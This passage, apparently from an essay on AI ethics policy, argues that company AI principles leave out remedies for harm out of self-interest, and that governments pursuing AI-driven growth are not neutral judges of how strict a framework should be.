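The lack of remedies in all five company lists is a better test of whether audience or self-interest shapes them. A company can't so easily pass the duty to provide remedies to the government when its own product caused the harm, and its customers would presumably welcome a way to complain. If audience were the main influence, remedies ought to be common, so their absence suggests self-interest. The companies may have complaints procedures elsewhere, but they have chosen not to include them in the standard by which others judge their AI.

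Governments that hope to gain from a national AI industry, or that use AI themselves, are not neutral judges of how strict a framework should be. Schiff and colleagues found that public bodies openly gave economic growth a high priority, with no matching increase in attention to inequality or human rights. Some treated ethical concerns as possible barriers to innovation.
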